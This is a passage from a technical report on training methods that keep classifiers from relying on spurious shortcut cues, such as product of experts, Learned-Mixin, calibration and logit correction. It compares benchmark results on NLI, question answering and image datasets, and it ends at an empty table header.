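Let q be the true posterior, the actual probability of each class given the whole input. Cross-entropy is lowest when the combined prediction equals q. Since p̂ is proportional to p × b, the best main model satisfies

p ∝ q / b.

Suppose an input's only evidence is the cue, which is right 80% of the time, so q = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). A main model free of the shortcut should give each class 1/3, and it does if the shortcut model's output b equals q. But if b = (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the ratios q/b are 0.89, 2 and 2, which rescale to about (0.18, 0.41, 0.41). The main model is now biased against the class that the cue indicates. An underconfident shortcut model has the opposite effect. With b = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the main model gives the cue's class 0.57, keeping part of the shortcut.

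Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, prove a more general version for two equally common classes. They consider inputs to which the shortcut model assigns the same probability of a class, and look at the gap between that probability and the actual frequency of the class among those inputs. Once the gap exceeds a threshold, widening it further makes the main model agree less often with the label that the real signal supports. The threshold tends to be lower when the real signal leaves the label uncertain.

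A second theorem, on in-distribution accuracy, shows that the main model predicts something other than the most likely label exactly when the shortcut model's probability for that label, b, exceeds q. If q is 0.7 and b is 0.8, the main model chooses the other class, because 0.7/0.8 is smaller than 0.3/0.2. An overconfident shortcut model can therefore reduce accuracy both in distribution and under shift.

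One remedy is to calibrate the shortcut model before using it. Temperature scaling divides all its logits by one number, chosen to minimise cross-entropy. For example, a temperature of 1.39 turns probabilities of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) into (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Dirichlet calibration applies a learned matrix to the log-probabilities, so it can correct each class differently and may change which class ranks first.

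Xiong and colleagues tested both on MNLI and on FEVER, a dataset in which a model decides whether evidence supports a claim. The FEVER shortcut model reads only the claim, and in the shifted test set the claim alone is uninformative. The shifted test set for MNLI is HANS. Each cell gives shifted accuracy, then in-distribution accuracy.

| Shortcut model | Plain training | Product, no calibration | Product, temperature scaling | Product, Dirichlet calibration |
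|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, claim only | 56.5 / 87.1 | 62.0 / 84.0 | 63.3 / 82.0 | 65.9 / 87.1 |
| MNLI, word overlap | 61.2 / 84.2 | 68.1 / 82.8 | 69.1 / 83.9 | 70.7 / 84.1 |
| MNLI, BERT trained on 2,000 pairs | 61.2 / 84.2 | 69.0 / 80.7 | 69.9 / 82.1 | 70.7 / 82.3 |

Accuracy on the shifted test data improves in every row, but better calibration may not be the only cause. Dirichlet calibration also raised the word-overlap model's accuracy from 54.8% to 69.9%, so the gain in that row could come from having a stronger shortcut model. Temperature scaling cannot change the shortcut model's accuracy, but its gains on HANS are only about one point, well within the variation between runs.

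The last row is a better test of Dirichlet calibration, because the shortcut model's accuracy hardly changed (63.2% to 63.4%) while its calibration error fell from 7.4 to 1.5. The in-distribution gain of 1.6 points is several times the standard deviation. The gain on HANS is less certain, partly because the researchers stopped the calibrated runs an epoch earlier after seeing them converge faster on that test set.

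Two further results fit the second theorem. A shortcut model that read only the MNLI hypothesis was underconfident, and calibrating it lowered the main model's in-distribution accuracy from 83.2% to 82.7%. When the researchers varied the temperature by hand, in-distribution accuracy rose as the shortcut model became less confident. Calibration gave no consistent benefit on photographs. Xiong and colleagues suggest that people disagree less about whether a picture shows a bird than about whether one sentence entails another, so the real signal is more certain and calibration matters less.

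Calibrating the shortcut model takes little compute and is worth doing, but it requires held-out predictions, because calibrating on examples the model has memorised would make it look more reliable than it is. Xiong and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation within the training set for the Dirichlet method.

### A gate on the shortcut model

Even a well-calibrated shortcut model can be wrong about a recognisable group of examples. Clark and colleagues built such a case, a version of MNLI called Dependent, by adding a token to each end of the hypothesis. In 80% of examples, the last token is "0" and the first token indicates the correct label with 90% probability. In the other 20%, the last token is "1" and the first token is random. The shortcut model is given only the first token.

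Across the whole dataset, the first token indicates the correct class about 79% of the time, so a calibrated shortcut model always gives the indicated class a probability of about 0.79. The main model also receives the last token. When that token is "1", the first token carries no information about the class, and without other evidence q is 1/3 for each class. The formula p ∝ q / b then gives the indicated class a probability of only about 0.06, because the main model has learned to subtract the shortcut model's contribution and still does so after training, when that contribution is no longer added. When the last token is "0", the first token is more reliable than b implies, and the formula gives the indicated class about 0.55, so the main model still relies partly on the shortcut.

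Clark and colleagues found this over-subtraction in the trained model. On examples ending in "1", the model gave the class indicated by the first token an average probability of 22.5%, compared with the 33% an unbiased model would give. The average is above 6% because the sentences also provide evidence.

Their second method, Learned-Mixin, lets the main model decide how much of the shortcut model's prediction to use on each example:

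p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) log b).

The gate g(x) is a single number computed from the main model's last hidden layer. A softplus function, log(1 + e^z), keeps it positive so it cannot reverse the cue. The method is plain training at g = 0 and the product of experts at g = 1. Values above 1 sharpen the shortcut model's prediction. For b = (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), a gate of 0.5 reduces the first probability to 0.68, and a gate of 2 raises it to 0.99.

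On Dependent, the gate worked as intended. It was 0.00 on examples ending in "1" and averaged 1.91 on the rest, where the first token is more reliable than it is overall. On examples ending in "1", the main model gave 34.5% to the class indicated by the first token, close to the 33% expected without bias.

The gate also creates a loophole. The main model can learn the cue itself and set g(x) to zero, which lowers the loss as well as plain training does and leaves the shortcut in place. To prevent this, Learned-Mixin+H adds an entropy penalty to the loss:

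λ × H(softmax(g(x) log b)).

Entropy, H, is highest when all classes have equal probability. For the b above, it is 1.10 at g = 0, 0.39 at g = 1 and 0.04 at g = 2, so a larger gate always reduces the penalty. If λ is too large, the gate grows beyond what the data justifies and makes the shortcut model overconfident. With q = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and g = 2, for example, the best main model would give the cue's class a probability of only 0.01. The right λ varies widely between tasks. Clark and colleagues used values from 0.005 to 2.0 and chose them on the test data.

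### Three artificial cues in MNLI

Clark and colleagues compared the methods on Dependent and two simpler datasets. In Indicator, the hypothesis starts with a token that matches the label 80% of the time. In Excluder, the token matches the label only 3% of the time, so it usually rules out one class. In each case the shortcut model reads only the first token, and the shifted test set randomises the added tokens. The last row gives the accuracy of a model trained with randomised tokens, which is roughly the best a method can achieve without using the cue. Each cell gives shifted accuracy, then in-distribution accuracy.

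| Training method | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 69.4 / 86.5 | 68.1 / 83.6 | 63.2 / 87.9 |
| Example weighting | 75.4 / 82.7 | 70.4 / 83.3 | 69.8 / 85.5 |
| Product of experts | 76.3 / 81.3 | 77.3 / 80.4 | 71.9 / 85.0 |
| Learned-Mixin | 76.3 / 81.4 | 77.8 / 78.9 | 75.8 / 77.7 |
| Learned-Mixin+H | 76.8 / 77.7 | 77.9 / 78.6 | 75.8 / 76.7 |
| Trained on randomised tokens | 78.9 / 78.9 | 78.9 / 78.9 | 78.9 / 78.9 |

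The gap between the two numbers in a cell shows how much the main model still relies on the token. On Indicator, the gap shrinks from 17.1 points with plain training to 5.0 with the product and 0.9 with Learned-Mixin+H. Most of the lost in-distribution accuracy therefore came from the token. Some of the loss has another cause, because even in-distribution Learned-Mixin+H scores about one point below the model trained on randomised tokens.

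Ensembling does much better than example weighting on Excluder, where, as described earlier, weighting has little effect. A typical prediction from the shortcut model is b = (0.03, 0.485, 0.485), so the gradient on the excluded class starts at 0.03, compared with 0.33 under plain training. The main model therefore gets little training signal to learn that the token rules out this class, and shifted accuracy rises by more than nine points.

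On Dependent, the product of experts closes just over half the gap between plain training and training on randomised tokens, and Learned-Mixin closes four fifths. The entropy penalty barely improves shifted accuracy there because the gate does not collapse.

These conditions are favourable because the shortcut model receives exactly the cue that the researchers added. In a similar test on SNLI, an older natural language inference dataset, He and colleagues added a feature that reveals the label in a varying share of training examples. As this share grew, models trained in the usual way got much worse, while the accuracy of models trained with the product stayed roughly constant.

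### Distractor sentences and missing question types

Clark and colleagues also tested the methods on SQuAD, in which a model answers a question by marking a span of words in a passage. They treated this as two classification problems, one for the first word of the answer and one for the last, and ensembled each separately. They used the shifted test set with distractor sentences and the shortcut model that ignores pronouns and numbers, both described earlier.

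A second test, TriviaQA-CP, was built from a collection of trivia questions. One version holds out all questions about locations for testing, and another holds out all questions about people. A model trained without location questions can learn that place names are rarely the answer. The shortcut model for this cue receives only tags that mark words as names of people, places and other entities.

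The SQuAD column gives F1 scores, and the TriviaQA-CP columns give the percentage of answers that match exactly. Each cell lists the shifted score first.

| Training method | SQuAD with distractors | TriviaQA-CP, locations | TriviaQA-CP, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 42.54 / 80.61 | 41.23 / 59.27 | 39.69 / 55.26 |
| Example weighting | 41.55 / 80.59 | 40.14 / 59.18 | 39.96 / 55.38 |
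| Product of experts | 47.17 / 78.63 | 44.42 / 60.02 | 40.58 / 55.20 |
| Learned-Mixin | 42.25 / 80.39 | 41.15 / 61.64 | 41.31 / 56.08 |
| Learned-Mixin+H | 51.84 / 75.94 | 47.77 / 57.74 | 44.37 / 54.83 |

Without the entropy penalty, the gate averaged only 0.13 on SQuAD and 0.25 on the location questions, so the shifted scores barely differed from those of plain training. The penalty raised the averages to 5.16 and 5.01. Clark and colleagues attribute the high values on SQuAD to the shortcut model being weak. It gives every word in a sentence the same score, so its prediction remains spread out even after scaling.

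Learned-Mixin+H has the highest shifted score in every column, but on SQuAD it loses 4.7 points in-distribution while gaining 9.3 on the shifted test. The product gains 4.6 points and loses 2.0, a similar ratio, and has no penalty weight to tune. With the cruder shortcut model that keeps pronouns and numbers, Learned-Mixin+H gains 5.8 points and loses 6.5. The SQuAD gains may not come entirely from better reading. Because the distractors closely resemble the question, a model that had merely learned to avoid the best-matching sentence would also do better on this test and worse on ordinary passages.

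In-distribution performance drops much less on TriviaQA-CP, and on the location questions the product even improves both scores. The gains are smaller for questions about people. Clark and colleagues suggest that the main model struggles to tell people from organisations and other named entities, so it never learns a strong bias against people as answers.

Learned-Mixin+H also performed best of these methods on VQA-CP, a visual question answering test. On HANS with BERT, however, the example-weighting baseline beat all three ensembles.

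### Examples that the shortcut already solves

Clark and colleagues object that their own methods effectively shrink the training set, because the main model learns little from examples the shortcut model already predicts well. In the three-class case, an aligned example pushes the true class up by 0.10 instead of 0.67, even if it contains good evidence apart from the cue. They argue that training would ideally make the main model solve such examples without relying on the cue.

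He and colleagues give the same explanation for the in-distribution losses of their method. They also found that the method converged slowly, so they trained BERT for eight epochs instead of four. Deleting the examples that the shortcut model solves reduced in-distribution accuracy much more than their method did.

In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) found that a product of experts trained on MNLI lost in-distribution accuracy mostly on examples that the shortcut model could solve. Adding the shortcut model back at test time restored the lost accuracy, but performance on HANS fell back to its original poor level.

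Confidence regularisation keeps the examples that the shortcut model gets right, but makes their training targets less certain. A teacher model, trained in the ordinary way, first predicts the class probabilities. The method then raises each probability to the power 1 − β and rescales the results to sum to 1, where β is the probability that the shortcut model gives to the correct label. If the teacher predicts (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and β is 0.9, the new target is about (0.40, 0.30, 0.30), so the main model still learns which answer is right but learns to be less confident about it.

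For a model trained on MNLI, confidence regularisation raised accuracy on HANS from 61.1% to 69.1%, about as much as the product did, without lowering in-distribution accuracy. It worked less well for detecting duplicate questions, where word overlap alone solved almost 80% of the training pairs, so most targets were nearly uniform. On shifted pairs that share many words but are not duplicates, confidence regularisation raised accuracy from 9.8% to 19.8%, while the product reached 49.9%. However, the product lowered accuracy on shifted pairs that are duplicates from 96.9% to 71.0%, compared with 91.0% for confidence regularisation.

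Another option is to add ordinary cross-entropy to the product's loss, which Sanh and colleagues did with a weight of 0.3. In the three-class example, this increases the push on an aligned example from 0.10 to 0.30. It also brings back part of the shortcut, because the average gradient on the cue's class changes from zero to −0.17. On MNLI, the added term raised in-distribution accuracy from 81.4% to 83.3% but lowered accuracy on the conflicting half of HANS from 56.4% to 41.4%. On SQuAD, it improved both scores, from 83.1 to 86.5 on ordinary passages and from 54.9 to 56.8 on those with distractors. Sanh and colleagues suspect that their weak learner had picked up useful information on SQuAD, which the product alone then discouraged.

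A fixed mixture treats all examples alike, but the main model may not use the shortcut in every example that contains one. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, looked at examples that both a shortcut model and a plainly trained BERT classify correctly. They removed one word at a time and recorded how much each model's score for the right answer changed. The two models relied on clearly different words in about a third of these examples on MNLI, and in close to half on FEVER when TinyBERT was the shortcut model. In one case, the shortcut model relied mostly on the word "never", while BERT also compared "worked" in the premise with "never worked" in the hypothesis. Human judgements of 1,000 examples agreed well with the automatic measure. Relying on different words doesn't prove that BERT was reasoning properly, since it may have used another shortcut.

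Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2023), in *Guide the Learner*, use this comparison to set the mixture separately for each example. They calculate how strongly each input word affects each model's prediction and measure the similarity ρ between the two patterns, from 0 to 1. The loss is

ρ* × (product-of-experts loss) + α × (1 − ρ*) × (ordinary cross-entropy),

where ρ* is ρ raised to the power P^β, P is the combined model's probability for the correct label, and α and β are settings. Here β is unrelated to the β in confidence regularisation. Suppose α and β are both 1 and the models rely on very different words, with ρ = 0.2. If the combined prediction is right with P = 0.95, ρ* is 0.22 and ordinary cross-entropy dominates, so the main model can learn from the example. If P is 0.05, ρ* is 0.92 and the product dominates, which keeps the strong signal from conflicting examples.

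Modarressi and colleagues reran the earlier methods and averaged six runs of each. On MNLI, their method scored 82.8% in-distribution and 68.1% on HANS. The product alone scored 81.1% and 68.0%, and the fixed mixture 83.3% and 66.6%. Compared with the product alone, the new method recovered some in-distribution accuracy and kept the gain on HANS.

On FEVER's shifted test, Modarressi and colleagues' method reached 67.0%, compared with 62.6% for Sanh and colleagues' fixed mixture. Most of that difference comes from replacing TinyBERT with a shortcut model that reads only the claim. With the same claim-only model and no similarity measure, a mixture of the two losses scored 65.2%. The similarity measure therefore added 1.8 points, which is less than the standard deviation of either method, and in-distribution accuracy was 0.6 points lower.

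## Scaling by the shortcut model and correcting for frequency

Other methods use the shortcut model to multiply the main model's logits, scale the loss of whole examples, or count how often each label occurs with each value of the cue, rather than to add log-probabilities. Logit correction uses such counts, and its loss is the same as that of a product of experts with a very simple shortcut model.

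### A mask on the logits

RUBi, the visual question answering method of Cadene and colleagues, multiplies. For each picture and question, training goes through these steps:

1. The main model encodes the picture and the question, combines them, and computes a logit for each of 3,000 possible answers.
2. A question-only branch takes the question encoding and outputs one number per answer.
3. A sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns each number into a value between 0 and 1. These values form the mask.
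4. The method multiplies each logit by its mask value and applies softmax to the products. The cross-entropy of this masked prediction is the main loss.
5. A small classifier on top of the branch also predicts the answer from the question alone. The cross-entropy of that prediction is the question-only loss.

Training minimises the sum of the two losses. The main loss updates the main model, the question encoder that both parts share, and the network that produces the mask. The question-only loss updates the mask network and the small classifier. As in the end-to-end method described earlier, it does not update the shared encoder. When Cadene and colleagues removed the question-only loss, accuracy fell for all three main models they tried, by almost five points for one of them.

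Their example is a question about the colour of a banana. The mask is 0.8 for "yellow" and lower for "green" and "white". If the banana is yellow, the mask raises the probability of the right answer from 0.80 to 0.94, so the loss falls from 0.22 to 0.06. If the banana is green, the mask lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.50 to 0.30, so the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20.

This works only if the logits are positive, because a small mask value pulls a logit towards zero, which lowers a positive logit but raises a negative one. If the logits are 4.1 for yellow and 2.7 for green, and the mask values are 0.8 and 0.2, the masked logits are 3.28 and 0.54, and the probability of yellow rises from 0.80 to 0.94, as in the example. Subtracting 5 from both original logits leaves the main model's own prediction unchanged, because softmax depends only on differences. But the mask then turns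 logits of −0.9 and −2.3 into −0.72 and −0.46, so the probability of yellow falls from 0.80 to 0.44, and the loss on a yellow banana rises from 0.22 to 0.83.

For the same reason, the loss does not determine what the main model will predict without the mask. If the question is the only evidence and 90% of bananas are yellow, the loss is lowest when the masked prediction is 90% yellow. With the mask above, three different pairs of logits for yellow and green achieve this:

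| Main model's logits | Masked logits | Prediction after removing the mask |
|---|---|---|
| −0.13 and −11.5 | −0.10 and −2.3 | almost certainly yellow |
| 3.6 and 3.5 | 2.9 and 0.7 | about even |
| 6.1 and 13.5 | 4.9 and 2.7 | almost certainly green |

In logit ensembling, the shortcut model's probabilities determine the best main model through the formula p ∝ q / b. The result of using RUBi's mask also depends on where training happens to place the logits. The mask hardly changes the prediction while all logits are near zero, so RUBi begins much like plain training.

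The method nevertheless raised accuracy on the shifted test VQA-CP from 38.5% to 47.1%. Replacing the sigmoid with a function that cuts off negative values but has no upper limit lowered accuracy by 7.1 points, and adding the branch's output to the logits instead of multiplying them by it lowered accuracy by even more. The result for addition is weak evidence about logit ensembling, which adds log-probabilities rather than the branch's activations.

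### Scaling the loss of each example

As the previous section showed, example weighting changes only the size of an example's gradient, not its direction.

The baseline of Clark and colleagues weights each example's loss by 1 − b_y, where b_y is the probability that the shortcut model gives to the true class. For the three-class inputs in the previous section, the shortcut model outputs (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and the main model has learned nothing yet. The aligned example has a weight of 0.1, so the gradient on its true class shrinks from −0.67 to −0.07. The conflicting example has a weight of 0.95, so its gradient is −0.63. Ensembling gave gradients of −0.10 for the aligned example and −0.95 for the conflicting one.

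Debiased focal loss, which *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* introduced, raises the same weight to a power:

loss = −(1 − b_y)^γ × log p_y.

Setting γ to 0 gives plain training, and setting it to 1 gives Clark and colleagues' baseline. The paper's default is 2.

To see how strongly each setting corrects, suppose the shortcut model is calibrated, so that 90% of inputs with this cue belong to class 1 and 5% to each of the other two classes. The last column below gives class 1's share of these inputs after weighting. If the cue no longer carried any information, that share would be 33%.

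| Weight | Aligned example | Conflicting example | Weighted share of class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain training) | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| 1 − b_y | 0.10 | 0.95 | 49% |
| (1 − b_y)² | 0.01 | 0.90 | 9% |
| 1 / b_y | 1.11 | 20 | 33% |

The baseline leaves part of the shortcut in place, while the focal loss with γ = 2 turns the cue into evidence against class 1. A γ of about 1.3 would balance this example, but the γ needed depends on b. With two classes, weighting by 1 − b_y balances the data exactly, because the weighted totals b(1 − b) and (1 − b)b are equal. Weighting by 1/b_y balances any number of classes, but gives rare examples very large weights.

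Raising γ improves shifted accuracy but increasingly lowers in-distribution accuracy. For BERT trained on MNLI, γ = 2 raised accuracy on HANS from 61.9% to 69.3% and lowered in-distribution accuracy by 0.6 points. With γ = 3, which the researchers chose by looking at results on HANS, accuracy on HANS reached 72.0% and the in-distribution loss was 1.8 points. The loss can be much larger for a weaker model. With γ = 2, InferSent, an older sentence encoder, lost 10.7 points on ordinary SNLI pairs and gained 4.1 on pairs that a model reading only the hypothesis gets wrong. The kind of overcorrection shown in the table may explain part of that loss.

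*Learning from Failure*, the method of Nam and colleagues, computes its weights from the losses of its two networks. If ℓ_s is the shortcut network's loss on an example and ℓ_m the main network's, the weight is

ℓ_s / (ℓ_s + ℓ_m).

On the coloured digits from the start of the report, a network that uses only colour has a loss of 8.0 on conflicting images and 0.003 on aligned ones. A main network still at chance has a loss of 2.3 on both. Each conflicting image therefore gets a weight of 0.78 and each aligned image 0.0013, so three conflicting images in a thousand carry nearly two thirds of the total weight. As the main network learns a conflicting image, ℓ_m falls and the weight approaches 1, which partly offsets the shrinking gradient.

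With only three conflicting images, most of the gradient comes from images that a large network can memorise without learning shape. If there are no conflicting images, weighting has none to emphasise.

The same difficulty arises when only some combinations of label and cue are missing. Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, tested this with photographs of a robot arm holding coloured objects. The task is to name the object's shape. Training includes every shape and every colour but not every pairing, and the test includes the missing pairings. Existing methods mostly failed to improve on plain training. The reason is that if training contains blue spheres and blue cones but no blue cubes, every blue image lowers the logit for "cube", however that image is weighted. The network therefore learns that blue objects are not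 cubes.

### Deriving the correction

*Avoiding Spurious Correlations via Logit Correction* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) starts from the goal of training a classifier with high group-balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies in all groups. A group is one combination of a label y and a cue value a, such as landbirds photographed over water. Each group counts equally, however few examples it has.

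For a given input x, answering y is correct for the groups whose label is y. The contribution of that answer to group-balanced accuracy is proportional to how common x is within each of these groups, Σ_a P(x | y, a). Bayes' rule gives

P(x | y, a) = P(y, a | x) × P(x) / P(y, a).

P(x) is the same for every possible answer, so the best answer is the label with the largest value of

Σ_a P(y, a | x) / P(y, a).

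Liu and colleagues then assume that the input shows the cue clearly, as a photograph shows either water or land. Only the term for the visible value, a_x, remains in the sum, and the best answer has the largest P(y | x) / P(y, a_x). If f_y is the logit of a network that predicts P(y | x), taking logarithms turns this into

f_y − ln P(y, a_x).

A user could train a network in the ordinary way and subtract the second term afterwards. That would not rescue a network that had learned only the background, since subtracting the background's contribution would leave no evidence about the bird. Logit correction therefore puts the term into training. It minimises the cross-entropy of

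softmax(f_y + ln P(y, a_x))

and uses f_y alone at test time. The sum has to match the label frequencies in the training data, so f_y only has to supply what the frequency term does not explain.

Suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, and 95% of each appear on the matching background. Waterbirds on water then make up 47.5% of the data and landbirds on water make up 2.5%, so a water background alone gives odds of 19 to 1 for a waterbird. If the correct probability of a waterbird given the whole photograph is 70%, the odds are only 2.3 to 1. The evidence from the bird itself must therefore favour a landbird by about 8 to 1, so the corrected classifier predicts "landbird".

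### A table of counts as the shortcut model

The joint frequency splits into two factors:

ln P(y, a) = ln P(y | a) + ln P(a).

P(a), the overall frequency of the cue value, is the same for every label, so it adds the same constant to every logit and does not change the softmax output. In the bird example, adding ln 0.475 and ln 0.025 has the same effect as adding ln 0.95 and ln 0.05.

The loss is therefore that of a product of experts in which b_y = P(y | a_x). The shortcut model is a table with one row for each cue value, and each row records how often each label occurs with that value. Everything in the previous section about the gradient of a product applies here. Tsirigotis and colleagues call their version logit adjustment and write it with ln P(y | a) from the start.

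This equivalence also implies that leaving out the division by the class frequency p(c), as Clark and colleagues did, suits group-balanced accuracy, which gives every group the same weight.

The usual shortcut model gives every example its own probabilities and may be overconfident. A table averages over all examples with the same cue value, so its probabilities are calibrated on the training set if the cue values are correct. But it can represent only cues with a limited number of distinct values, and it assigns the same probabilities to an image with a faint trace of water as to one of open sea.

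The table also shows why correction can work when some combinations are missing. If the training data has no blue cubes, P(cube | blue) is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, or a large negative number in practice. "Cube" then drops out of the softmax for blue images, so these images no longer push its logit down. In the robot-arm test, the method of Tsirigotis and colleagues was the only one that consistently improved on plain training. It still needs each colour to occur with at least two shapes. If every blue object were a sphere, P(sphere | blue) would be 1, the loss on blue images would be zero, and the main model would learn nothing from them.

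### The correction as a margin

With two classes, y and y′, the corrected loss is

log(1 + exp(f_y′ − f_y + ln[P(y′, a) / P(y, a)])).

The last term gives the wrong class a head start. For a landbird over water, it equals ln 19, or about 2.94. If the main model's two logits are equal, the loss is ln 20, or about 3.0, and the landbird logit must exceed the waterbird logit by 2.94 before the loss falls to 0.69, where plain training would have started. For a waterbird over water, the term is −2.94, and the loss is only 0.05 when the logits are equal.

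The correction thus pushes the classifier towards a larger margin, meaning a larger lead of the true class over its closest rival, on rare combinations. Liu and colleagues connect this to the geometric imbalance that Nagarajan and colleagues described. They argue that plain training pushes towards equal margins for common and rare groups, while a classifier that avoids the cue needs larger margins on the rare ones. Consistent with this, their measurements on coloured digits and bird photographs showed larger margins on common groups after plain training and much larger margins on rare groups after logit correction.

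### Estimating the frequencies

When the training data has cue labels, P(y, a) can be estimated by counting. Liu and colleagues assume no such labels exist. They train a shortcut network with generalised cross-entropy alongside the main network, and treat the shortcut network's predictions as guesses about the cue.

This requires a link between labels and cue values. In the simplest case, each label has one typical cue value, such as water for waterbirds. If the shortcut network predicts "waterbird", the method records the background as water. The true label is known, so a landbird that the network classifies as a waterbird counts towards the combination of landbird and water. The method keeps a running average of these estimates and updates it with every batch. Updating only once per pass through the data worked significantly worse, probably because the shortcut network changes quickly early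 in training and the estimates lagged behind it.

The assumed link between digit and colour need not be exact. Liu and colleagues gave the digits 0 and 1 the same colour and made 0.5% of the training images conflicting. Accuracy was 65.3% when the method wrongly assumed a separate colour for each digit and 65.1% when it used the real pairing. When they gave one digit two typical colours, accuracy was 72.0% with the wrong assumption and 72.3% with the real pairing.

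The quality of the shortcut network matters more. On the bird photographs, worst-group accuracy was 84.2% with q = 0.1, which makes the generalised loss close to ordinary cross-entropy, and 90.7% with q = 0.8.

Tsirigotis and colleagues separate the two training stages in their method, uLA. They first train an encoder by self-supervised learning, which uses images without labels. They then train a linear classifier on the frozen features to serve as the shortcut model. To fill the table, they average this classifier's predicted probabilities over the training set for each true label. A temperature adjusts how confident the probabilities are. Because the shortcut model stays fixed, they can also use it to help choose the main model's settings and stopping point without cue labels.

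### How much the correction contributes

Liu and colleagues evaluated logit correction on three common image datasets. Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and about 95% of the waterbirds in its training set are on water. CelebA contains about 200,000 portraits of celebrities. The task is to recognise blond hair, and over 94% of the blond people in the training set are women. In bFFHQ, the task is to tell young faces from old ones, and all but 0.5% of the training images show young women or old men. The table gives worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds and CelebA, and accuracy on conflicting examples for bFFHQ.

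| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | bFFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 62.9 | 46.9 | 56.7 |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0 | 77.2 | 62.2 |
| Just Train Twice | 85.8 | 81.5 | 65.3 |
| Logit correction with Group MixUp | 90.5 | 88.1 | 70.0 |
| GroupDRO, with cue labels | 91.4 | 88.9 | – |

Just Train Twice first trains a plain network, then trains a second one with a fixed extra weight on the examples the first misclassified. Logit correction beat both weighting methods on all three datasets. On Waterbirds and CelebA, it came within a point of GroupDRO.

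Part of the gain comes from Group MixUp, a separate technique that creates more varied conflicting examples. It takes an image that the shortcut network misclassifies and blends it with an ordinary image of the same class, for example a landbird over water with a landbird over land. The misclassified image makes up more than half of the blend, and the method blends the frequency terms in the same proportion.

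An ablation on bFFHQ tested Group MixUp and the correction separately. Accuracy was 56.9% with neither, 63.2% with Group MixUp alone, 66.5% with the correction alone, and 69.7% with both. Learning from Failure, which has the same two-network design but weights examples instead of applying the correction, scored 62.2%. Replacing weighting with correction therefore added about 4.3 points, and Group MixUp added a further 3.2. The standard deviation for Learning from Failure was 1.6 points, so the advantage of correction is probably real, though one dataset is not enough to tell how general it is.

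Liu and colleagues also compared weighting with correction using the true groups, which removes differences in how well the methods find conflicting examples. They trained only the last layer of a pretrained network on photographs of ten kinds of object, where the cue was the type of image corruption. Group-balanced accuracy was 20.8% with plain training, 23.8% with weighting and 30.2% with correction. When they trained a full network, the accuracies were 39.5%, 42.1% and 54.3%.

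They explain the weak effect of weighting by citing proofs about linear classifiers with enough parameters to fit all the training data. If trained long enough, such a classifier reaches the same boundary with or without weights, because it can drive the loss on every example towards zero. The effect of a fixed correction should fade similarly. An offset of 2.94 matters a great deal when logits are around 5 and very little when they are in the hundreds. The margin argument is therefore most convincing for training that stops while the logits are still moderate.

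A later method shows that weighting can do much better than in these comparisons. GERNE, which Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2025), in *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning*, introduced, draws two batches at each step. One has the same correlation between label and cue as the training set, and the other has a weaker correlation. If L_b and L_w are the losses on the two batches, the network follows the gradient of

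L_w + β(L_w − L_b).

When β is positive, GERNE goes further in the direction that leads from the more biased batch to the less biased one. On average, this is equivalent to changing how often each group appears in training, so GERNE belongs with the example-weighting methods. If β is large enough, conflicting examples outweigh aligned ones.

Without cue labels for training, GERNE scored 77.3% on coloured digits with 0.5% conflicting examples, compared with 71.3% for logit correction, and 39.9% against 34.6% on the corrupted photographs with the same share. The two methods were nearly equal on bFFHQ, at 70.9% and 69.7%, and on digits with 5% conflicting examples, at 91.0% and 91.2%. Asaad and colleagues took the figures for logit correction from the original paper and used a different optimiser, so some of the gap may come from tuning. In another run, GERNE identified only about 28 of the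 249 conflicting digits and still reached roughly 70%, so a small set of correctly identified conflicting examples can be enough for weighting.

### Waterbirds and CelebA in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods score higher on both datasets, but many start from different pretrained networks. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) introduced PPA, which uses frozen features from CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. CLIP's text encoder supplies a direction in feature space for each class name, such as "waterbird". To build its shortcut model, PPA removes these directions from the image features and trains a linear classifier on the rest, which makes the classifier rely more on the background.

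The examples this classifier gets wrong are presumed to be the minority of each class. A second linear classifier, whose loss includes the log-frequency of each group, then learns to predict each example's group, which combines its class with whether the first classifier got it right. Finally, PPA sums the weights for the groups in each class to get an ordinary classifier. Summing the weights adds the groups' logits, which amounts to multiplying their corrected probabilities, whereas Liu and colleagues add the probabilities in their derivation. The two rules can give different predictions, so the step is best seen as an approximation.

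PPA's ablation gives further evidence for the frequency correction. With CLIP's ResNet-50 image network, worst-group accuracy was as follows:

| Version | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Plain linear classifier | 7.9 | 11.9 |
| Deletion of class directions, no correction | 54.4 | 29.4 |
| Correction, no deletion | 81.6 | 70.0 |
| Both | 84.3 | 91.1 |
| Correction with true groups | 86.8 | 91.5 |

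The frequency correction contributes most on Waterbirds, while both scaling and the correction are needed on CelebA. Zhu and colleagues also multiplied the log-frequency term by a factor τ. The best values were 1.2 on Waterbirds and 1.0 on CelebA, close to the derived value of 1. Average accuracy fell steadily as τ grew.

*Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents CHORD, which uses several pretrained networks to find conflicting examples. Each network gives a candidate split of every class into typical examples and outliers. CHORD tests each split in the main model's feature space by shrinking the features that separate the two subsets and checking which outliers move back towards their labelled class. It then samples those outliers more often when retraining the last layer, so it too relies on example weighting, combined with a change to the features.

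Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) present D2CP in *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*. The method uses an image-generating model to find candidate cues, removes directions associated with them from the main model's features, and trains with GroupDRO on the inferred groups. The table lists worst-group accuracy for these methods, none of which uses cue labels for training.

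| Method | Pretrained network | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
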